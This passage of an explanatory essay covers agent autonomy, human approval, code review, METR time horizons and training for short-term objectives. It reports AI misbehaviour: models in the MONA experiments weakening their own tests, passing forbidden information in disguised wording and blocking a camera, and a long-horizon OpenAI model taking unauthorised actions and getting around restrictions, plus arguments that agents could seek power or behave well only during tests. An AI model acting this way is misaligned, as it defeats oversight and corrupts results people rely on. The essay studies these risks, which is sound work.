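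Some of the difference between new and experienced users may have little to do with growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and new users may not yet have found the setting to change this. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

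Claude classified 73% of the actions in other companies' products as having some human involvement. This is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise the most complex tasks least closely, even though these are the hardest to follow.

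A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), shows which decisions users leave to the agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions overall, with about five for novices and twelve for experts, whose sessions also succeeded more often. These users seem to gain a great deal from not having to approve each step and much less from giving up control of the goal. However, the study excludes sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

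### Why deployed agents stop after a few steps

In other industries, many organisations deliberately limit how much an agent can do on its own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results concern the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. These systems came from 26 fields, most commonly finance, technology and corporate services.

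Of the 60 systems for which practitioners reported the number of steps, 68% ran at most ten before a human stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom only within each step. Only one team allowed unrestricted exploration, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

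Reliability was the main reason for these limits. Teams often lacked good tests for their agents, and errors became more common as tasks grew more complex. Some teams therefore didn't let their agents act at all. For instance, an agent that investigated faults in running software could write a report for the engineers but couldn't change the system.

The ten-step limit looks less strict when compared with Anthropic's figures, where an instruction to Claude Code also led to only about ten actions on average. A "step" in one study may not match an "action" in the other, but both suggest that long unsupervised runs were the exception in 2025. The survey's percentages are also rough, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and at events for agent developers. They warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

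### Whether the restraint will last

Much of this restraint was a response to the models of 2025. The teams that disclosed their models were using systems such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have since released much more capable ones. If a team stops its agent after ten steps because the agent often goes wrong by the twentieth, a better model removes the reason for stopping there. The research prototypes in the survey already ran for more steps than the deployed systems.

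Better models would not remove every reason for human approval. Five of the 20 teams had trouble fitting agents into older software with its own security and compliance requirements, a problem that lies in the company's systems. Other teams had no quick way to learn whether the agent was right. A programming agent can find many of its mistakes within minutes by running its code through a set of tests, but the insurance agent's mistakes may appear only later, as financial losses or delays in a patient's treatment. A more capable model doesn't make those consequences appear sooner, so an expert who reads the output before it goes out may be the only timely check.

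Pan and colleagues think that human involvement could remain a deliberate design principle. Their data on waiting times support this. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams in the case studies could let their agents work in the background. Several teams said their agents were still ten times faster than people doing the same work. In such settings, the delay Amdahl's law describes matters little.

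The delay from waiting for human approval may seem acceptable when customers compare an agent with a person, because the agent is still far faster. Once a competitor also has an agent, customers compare the two agents, and the one that waits for approval may look slow. Limits on how many steps an agent can take without approval will therefore probably disappear first in work that can be tested quickly and cheaply. Requirements for a human decision at particular points will probably last longer where errors take months to appear or the law requires human oversight.

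### Human review as the bottleneck in software

Software companies are already running short of reviewers. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main body of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the study compared the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

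The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. However, the researchers' main estimate was that AI alone caused an increase of 46%, and some of their other methods gave lower figures. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

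| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Much of the company's loss of human control over AI-written code came from the volume of work, before anyone formally granted the AI more autonomy. Human reviewers fell behind, their reviews became thinner, and automated reviewers took over part of the work. Late in the period, the company started to approve some pull requests automatically.

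It is unclear how much quality the company lost. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The missing reviews may rarely have caught anything serious, in which case giving them up did little harm, or the damage may take years to appear. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so few others are likely to match its gains.

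AI-written code may also take longer to check, though the 100-minute example assumed a fixed time. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author, but they went through no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026), which analyzed 278,790 review conversations, found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

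Human review is also declining in open-source projects for AI research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The share that received a formal human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of pull request, including those with no detectable AI involvement.

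*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between programmers who see human deliberation as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and those who want humans accountable at every step. The company StrongDM has taken the first view to its extreme by instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain from AI remains after the human stages of software production. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, with Microsoft's data on AI use. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work unattended, developers made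 180% more commits (small recorded changes to code), but worked on only 50% more projects and finished only 30% more releases.

Their explanation is that AI output and human effort complement each other, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two can't replace each other at all. As an illustration, suppose a stage of production combines AI-written code X and human effort H with equal weights:

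Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code X and human effort H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output Y by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed.

The human effort in the formula covers much more than approval. People also decide what a release should contain, get separate changes to work together and launch the product. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of them. A company that let AI merge its own code would still have to find customers. The gap between 180% and 30% therefore overstates what firms could gain by dropping code review, though review is clearly one of the things that hold them back. Demirer and colleagues also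 couldn't measure software quality directly, and they left out programs that companies build for internal use.

### Automatic approval becomes the default

Coding agents have traditionally asked for approval before individual actions, and this kind of approval is disappearing faster than the review of finished work in pull requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Claude Code used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests and, over time, stopped paying close attention to them. Users tired of the requests could confine the agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that takes effort to configure, or switch off permission requests entirely.

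In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode as a third choice, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), the classifier allows actions it classifies as safe, blocks risky ones and redirects the agent to another approach. The user receives an approval request only if the classifier keeps blocking the agent. At first, auto mode was available only on Team plans, and an administrator had to approve it.

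Five months later, on 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Vonk (2026) reports in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*. Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through cloud providers still had to switch it on, so that administrators could review the change first. Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Rivals are moving in a similar direction. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists an "Auto-review" feature and scheduled automations in OpenAI's Codex, and describes a style of work in which people step in only when something fails.

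Anthropic's case for the change rests partly on how people responded to different kinds of request. By August, people were approving 97% of requests for single actions, but Vonk reports that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. The contrast suggests that people think carefully about plans but often approve single actions without much thought. Still, a high approval rate doesn't prove that a check is useless, since the remaining 3% may include the few actions that matter most.

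The website Hyrax describes an Anthropic study in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while a classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If these figures hold in ordinary work, a user who gives up step-by-step approval loses very little protection. But the figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs, and the classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands. A user who has stopped watching may also be slower to notice any that get through.

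Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also claims that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Customers chose whether to adopt it, so the most productive ones may have switched first. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the extra pull requests would add to the queue for human review.

An AI agent that needs approval for every action is a weak product. Customers find it slow, many stop reading the requests, and some turn the safeguard off. But a system that asks only about a few important actions might suit them nearly as well as a fully autonomous one, so these problems don't show that customers need full autonomy.

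### Approving only the actions that cannot be undone

In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions in other companies' products were irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. If an agent performed 1,000 actions and a person needed 30 seconds to review each one, reviewing them all would take 500 minutes, more than a full working day. Reviewing only the eight irreversible ones would take four minutes and be less likely to tire the reviewer.

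The saving holds under less favourable assumptions. If the software that picks out irreversible actions also flags 5% of the harmless ones by mistake, the reviewer reads about 58 requests, which takes 29 minutes. If she needs ten minutes for each irreversible action, because she has to understand what led up to it, the eight reviews take 80 minutes. However, the agent may have to wait for her each time. If she takes 20 minutes to respond to each of the eight requests, the job takes at least 160 minutes longer, unless the agent can work on something else while it waits.

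Selective approval delays the pressure that Amdahl's law predicts but does not end it. Suppose the firm in the 100-minute example cuts its check from ten minutes to one. With AI ten times faster than a person, the job takes ten minutes with the check and nine without, so dropping the check saves little time. With AI a hundred times faster, the job takes 1.9 minutes with the check and 0.9 without. Dropping the check now makes the job 2.1 times faster, the same gain as dropping the ten-minute check when AI was ten times faster than a person. A higher volume of actions has a similar effect. A company whose agents take a million actions a day would have 8,000 irreversible ones to review each day, which is about 67 hours of work.

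The 0.8% figure is also an average that few businesses can apply to themselves. Nearly half the actions in the sample came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The share would be far higher for an agent that pays suppliers or writes to customers. Because Claude judged each action separately, the estimate also can't account for the combined effect of a series of actions.

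A series of actions can do harm even when each one is reversible. Suppose someone sends the building firm a forged letter with new bank details for its crane supplier. The bookkeeping assistant updates the supplier's record and marks the details as verified, both of which are easy to undo. A week later, a genuine invoice arrives from the supplier. The manager has to approve the payment, and she does so because she sees a familiar name and the right amount. The assistant pays the invoice, and the money goes to the fraudster. The time to check was when the bank details changed, but a rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions would not have applied then.

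Small actions can also add up. An assistant that may make payments of up to $1,000 without approval can lose $40,000 in 40 payments, and a programming agent can weaken a system's security through dozens of minor edits. An agent can even do harm without changing anything, if it shows sensitive information to the wrong person.

A firm can cover some of these gaps at little cost. It can cap the assistant's daily spending, require approval for changes to bank details or access rights, and have people inspect a sample of finished work. In two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, a second model scores its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. A system with checks like these still takes most actions without asking anyone, so its owner has given up a good deal of control. But a competitor that removed the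 remaining checks would gain only a little more speed until its AI became much faster.

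## Horizon: working on longer tasks

A building firm can gain from an assistant that completes longer tasks even if a manager still approves every payment. If the assistant handles only single invoices, the manager has to plan the month-end close herself, hand over each part and combine the results. An assistant that can do the whole close lets her hand over one job and read one draft. A longer horizon mainly saves this work of dividing and coordinating tasks, which often falls to one of the most expensive people in the firm.

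"Horizon" can mean the length of a task, the time a system works without a break, or how far ahead its objective reaches. If a firm takes two days to close its books for March, the software may work for only twenty minutes. Its objective may be limited to getting the March books right, or it may include the firm's profits over the next ten years.

How long a system works, how long its tasks would take a person, and how far ahead its objective reaches can vary separately. A program that watches a server for a year runs continuously, but each of its checks would take a person seconds. A program that answers a question about pensions finishes almost at once, but it may be maximising someone's income thirty years from now. Customers pay for completed tasks and want them sooner, so they have no reason to want a long working time for its own sake. Safety researchers worry most about how far ahead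 the objective reaches.

### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

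*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR applies the measure to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate instead. The model then attempts the same tasks, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

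METR then fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

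An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also restricts what counts as one task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. METR bases task lengths on the times of people who are new to the project, so an eight-hour task is one that a newly hired contractor could do in a day. An employee who knows the code might need much less time.

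### The latest estimates and their limits

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several well-known models. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the series in May 2026.

| Model | Release or preview | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
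| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster trend since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3, and one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of about 17. The 89-day estimate was probably slightly too short. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its calculations had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less.

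The highest values are also the least certain. METR can measure a model's horizon only if the suite includes both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and few of its tasks are still too hard for the strongest models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has urged people to take the warnings about noise literally. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore closer to a lower bound and isn't enough to show whether progress sped up in 2026.

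Even in the middle of the range, multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian let the relation between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans curve to fit the data. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute the exponential trend itself.

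In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

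### What a longer horizon is worth at work

Benchmark tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and a firm benefits only from the length of task that a model can complete in the firm's own work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

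The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in the workplace is widening. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than implied by METR's trend or by the growth forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Four months is a short period for comparing growth rates, however. Naam objects to the extrapolation of METR's chart. METR's measurements could be right for its own tasks and still be a poor guide for a firm deciding what it can hand over to AI next year.

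Long tasks have to be affordable as well. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value below that budget, and the human above it. METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The human figure is very uncertain, but the results agree with METR's earlier tests, in which agents did cheap, simple work well and fell behind as the budget grew. If that pattern holds, a customer would pay for an agent's first few hours and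 then give the job to a person.

Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* similarly argues that large companies won't hand over long jobs just because a model sets a new record on METR's chart. For many, the practical alternative is to divide a long job into parts and check each one.

### Cutting a long task into checked pieces

How well that alternative works depends on how success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying in each minute. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

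p(t) = 2^(−t/H)

H is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. One possible explanation is that long tasks consist of many small steps, failing any step ruins the whole task, and agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a firm gives it an 8-hour task. If it attempts the task in one go, it succeeds 25% of the time. The firm could instead split the task into eight one-hour pieces, with a checkpoint after each. The agent completes each piece 84% of the time, and when it fails, it repeats only that piece. Without repeats, the chance of getting all eight right would still be 25%, since 0.84^8 is about 0.25, so the entire gain comes from catching failures early. The chance of finishing rises to 81% with one repeat allowed per piece and 97% with two.

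Suppose another agent has a horizon of 100 hours. The table shows the average amount of work each agent attempts before the job is done, in hours of human time, if a failure in the undivided task is discovered only at the end.

| | Horizon of 4 hours | Horizon of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the 8-hour task in one go | 25% | 95% |
| Success on a one-hour piece | 84% | 99% |
| Work attempted if the whole task restarts | 32 hours | 8.5 hours |
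| Work attempted if only failed pieces restart | 9.5 hours | 8.1 hours |

The checkpoints save the weaker agent more than 22 hours of work and the stronger one less than half an hour, but they also add waiting time. If the agents work five times as fast as a person and each review delays them by half an hour, the weaker agent saves four and a half hours of working time but waits nearly three extra hours. The stronger agent saves five minutes and waits an extra three and a half hours.

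A developer that sells only an assistant for one-hour pieces of work gives up little while its models are unreliable, because careful customers would divide longer tasks anyway. As the models improve, the developer gives up more by withholding a longer horizon. By the time an agent can do a full day's work with 95% success, customers will regard the checkpoints between pieces as an obstacle, unless they want them for another reason, such as the chance to stop an agent that is doing something harmful.

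The success rate a customer requires makes a large difference here. Under the constant-rate model, an agent with a 4-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks of about three and a half minutes, and one with a 100-hour horizon on tasks of about an hour and a half. When a customer needs 99% success in one go, checkpoints stay useful much longer than one would expect from METR's headline figures.

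The calculation assumes that the work can be separated. A month-end close divides fairly well into matching bank transactions, finding missing receipts and making corrections. METR's long tasks, by definition, don't split easily into independent parts, so each new piece has to start with an account of what the agent has already tried. Somebody also has to decide how to divide the work, and a mistake in that decision can remain even if all eight pieces are done correctly.

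It also assumes reliable checks. If the reviewer misses one failure in five, the weaker agent's finished job is correct only about 74% of the time, however many repeats the firm allows. That is still three times the success rate of one unchecked attempt.

Finally, it assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise, since the model failed some tasks on every attempt. In the worst case, retrying never helps, and a person has to do the failed pieces herself. With eight one-hour pieces and a 16% failure rate, this would take her about an hour and a quarter, compared with eight hours for the whole job. Even then, checkpoints preserve most of the value, provided that she can do the work.

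### Testing the constant failure rate

The constant-rate model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be log(0.8)/log(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. In METR's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. The ratio is about 0.25, reasonably close to the prediction.

In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes. A constant failure rate during tasks would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. Opus 4.5 was much less reliable on short tasks than its performance on long ones would suggest.

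Some of the gap may be noise. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and at the bottom of that range the prediction would be about 35 minutes. But the models as a group also depart from a constant rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is Ord's model. With κ below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this in February 2026 and withdrew his assumption of a constant failure rate. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5. An unusually low κ would explain its short 80% horizon, but Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models. At a κ of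 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon is 44 minutes, still well above the measured 27 minutes.

This matters to a firm deciding where to put its checkpoints. A curve drawn through both of METR's figures for Opus 4.5 gives a success rate of 72% on one-hour pieces and 41% on an eight-hour task, whereas the constant rate gives 87% and 32%. On this curve, cutting the eight-hour task into one-hour pieces still reduces the average work attempted, from about 19 hours to 11, but this is a smaller saving than the drop from 25 hours to 9 that the constant rate predicts.

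Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't establish why the failure rate falls. One possible explanation is that an agent that has understood a task well enough to survive the start will probably finish it, but the same curve can arise if each task has a constant failure rate and the rates differ from task to task.

Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. Going from one hour to two lowers its success rate by 15 percentage points, while going from four hours to eight lowers it by only about 10. The agent's reliability doesn't change during any task, but it seems to improve as the agent goes on because most of the long tasks it completes are the easier kind.

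Zhao solves this by using repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success should be at least twice as long. For the leading models in METR's data, it was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, so two runs of the same task both succeeded more often than a constant or falling failure rate would predict.

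Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggest that the rates rise, as they would if errors compounded. Another explanation is that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it. The evidence is weaker in the newer data, where the result disappears for tasks whose length METR measured by timing people. The result also depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that runs of the same task are independent. Testing agents on the same task at several lengths could resolve more than fitting another curve to METR's results.

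The curves differ widely at very high reliability. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth the length that METR's does, though both fit the data about equally well. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at this extreme might take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. A firm that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred will therefore have to measure the success rate on its own work.

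### Short-term objectives

An agent can do long tasks without having objectives that extend beyond them. Carlsmith argues that capable planners with problematic objectives would have reason to seek power over people, because power helps with almost any goal. But it usually takes time to gain power and more time to benefit from it. A system whose objective ends in an hour therefore has less use for power than one trying to affect the next ten years, and little to gain from behaving well for months while it waits for an opportunity. For this reason, Carlsmith considers short-term objectives a possible way to make such systems safer. Some danger remains, since a system could still seize extra computing power to meet a deadline the same day.

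He has two doubts about relying on them. First, people have long-term goals, such as building up a company, and will want to automate working toward them. Second, training a system on long tasks may give it long-term objectives even if its developer never intended that.

Somebody who wants a long-term result can often manage the long-term goal herself and give an assistant only shorter tasks, which makes the doubt about demand weaker than it looks. The manager of the building firm may want it to be profitable in ten years. She can ask the assistant for this month's accounts, a cash forecast and a comparison of buying a crane with hiring one, then make the ten-year decisions herself. She loses something only if the assistant would have seen a connection across those jobs that she missed. That loss is small while she understands the business better than the assistant does. It would grow with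 a system that could foresee the effects of a decision better than she can, which is the case that concerns Carlsmith most.

If a developer rewards a system for the result of a week's work, training favours whatever makes the system attend to results a week away. The system might learn an objective that ends with the task, or it might learn to pursue a result for as long as that takes, with no natural limit. The two would look the same on every task of a week or less, so a developer can't tell from good performance in training which one the system has learned.

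### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents for long tasks without rewarding them for long-term results. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to raise the total of present and future rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An early action can thus earn credit for a reward that arrives many steps later, even if no human understands how it helped. MONA cuts this link. Training adjusts each action to raise only

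rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take a step that pays off later, as long as the overseer can see that it will. The foresight comes from the overseer's approval, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick whose benefit the overseer doesn't recognise.

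Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on problems where ordinary training teaches an agent to cheat in several steps. In a programming problem, a language model first wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so weak that faulty code passed, and its measured reward rose even as its code got worse. Under MONA, the model had no incentive to make its later step easier, and its final code was better.

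In another problem, a model assessed loan applications, and its reward favoured decisions based on information it was not supposed to use. Ordinary training taught the model to pass that information to its own later step in disguised wording, and MONA prevented this. In the last problem, an agent in a simple simulated world was meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and then push in more boxes. With MONA, it pushed in only one.

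These are encouraging results on small problems. The experiments with language models had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about tasks that take days. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier to deal with. The main commercial drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't appreciate. AlphaGo, for example, was rewarded for winning, so it could learn moves that experts would not have recommended. A developer that uses MONA might fall behind a rival that trains on final results, especially where success is easy to verify and human judgement is comparatively poor. Where results are hard to verify, an overseer's judgement is often the only training signal available, so using MONA would be much less of a disadvantage.

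MONA changes training to encourage shorter-term objectives without limiting the length of tasks. This makes it a better candidate for voluntary adoption than a limit on task length, because customers pay for long tasks and have no direct interest in how the developer assigned rewards.

### Restricting long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, instead propose a legal limit on "long-term planning agents", systems designed to make plans and to prefer one over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long period. If such an agent is trying to maximise its reward and is capable enough, it has a reason to secure the source of that reward and stop people from interfering.

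They don't think safety tests would solve this. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and a test realistic enough to fool it might have to give it a real opportunity to do harm. They therefore recommend that governments ban developers from building dangerously capable long-term planning agents. Regulators would estimate what resources, such as computing power, could produce such an agent, and require developers who have those resources to report what they are building.

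Such a rule would exempt many useful products, including an agent that spends two days on a task but has no objective beyond it. But the rule would be hard to apply to current models. A regulator can check how a developer calculated rewards during training and how long each training task lasted. It has no comparable way to measure how far ahead the resulting system's objective extends, and METR's horizon measures only the length of tasks the system can complete. A threshold based on the length of training tasks would be easier to enforce, but it would also cover agents that had learned only to finish long tasks.

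### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Employees found that it sometimes took actions they had not authorised, in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. When it met a technical restriction, it often kept trying and in some cases found a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

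The persistence that caused the trouble also made the model valuable, since a model that gives up at the first obstacle won't solve a problem that takes days. Controls on single actions also worked poorly, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Requiring approval only for irreversible payments failed to stop the forged bank details for the same reason.

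OpenAI paused internal access. Before restoring it, the company turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, because models had become worse at this as the work went on. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it so the user can decide whether to continue.

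OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access and, when it published several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. These results are OpenAI's assessment of its own model, and the replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

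The pause is evidence that a developer can withhold a long horizon for a while, under favourable conditions. The model was in limited internal use, so OpenAI had no paying customers to lose to a rival. When OpenAI restored access, it kept the long horizon but slightly reduced the model's autonomy by letting the monitor interrupt the work and return the decision to a person. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, but OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often.

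## Generality: one system for many kinds of work

The office manager at the building firm handles invoices every day, and occasionally has to draft a contract or answer a question about parental leave. A developer could sell her one general model for all of this, or a separate specialised model for each kind of work. With a general model, the developer can spread the cost of one large training run over many uses, but a specialised model can be much smaller and so cheaper to run.

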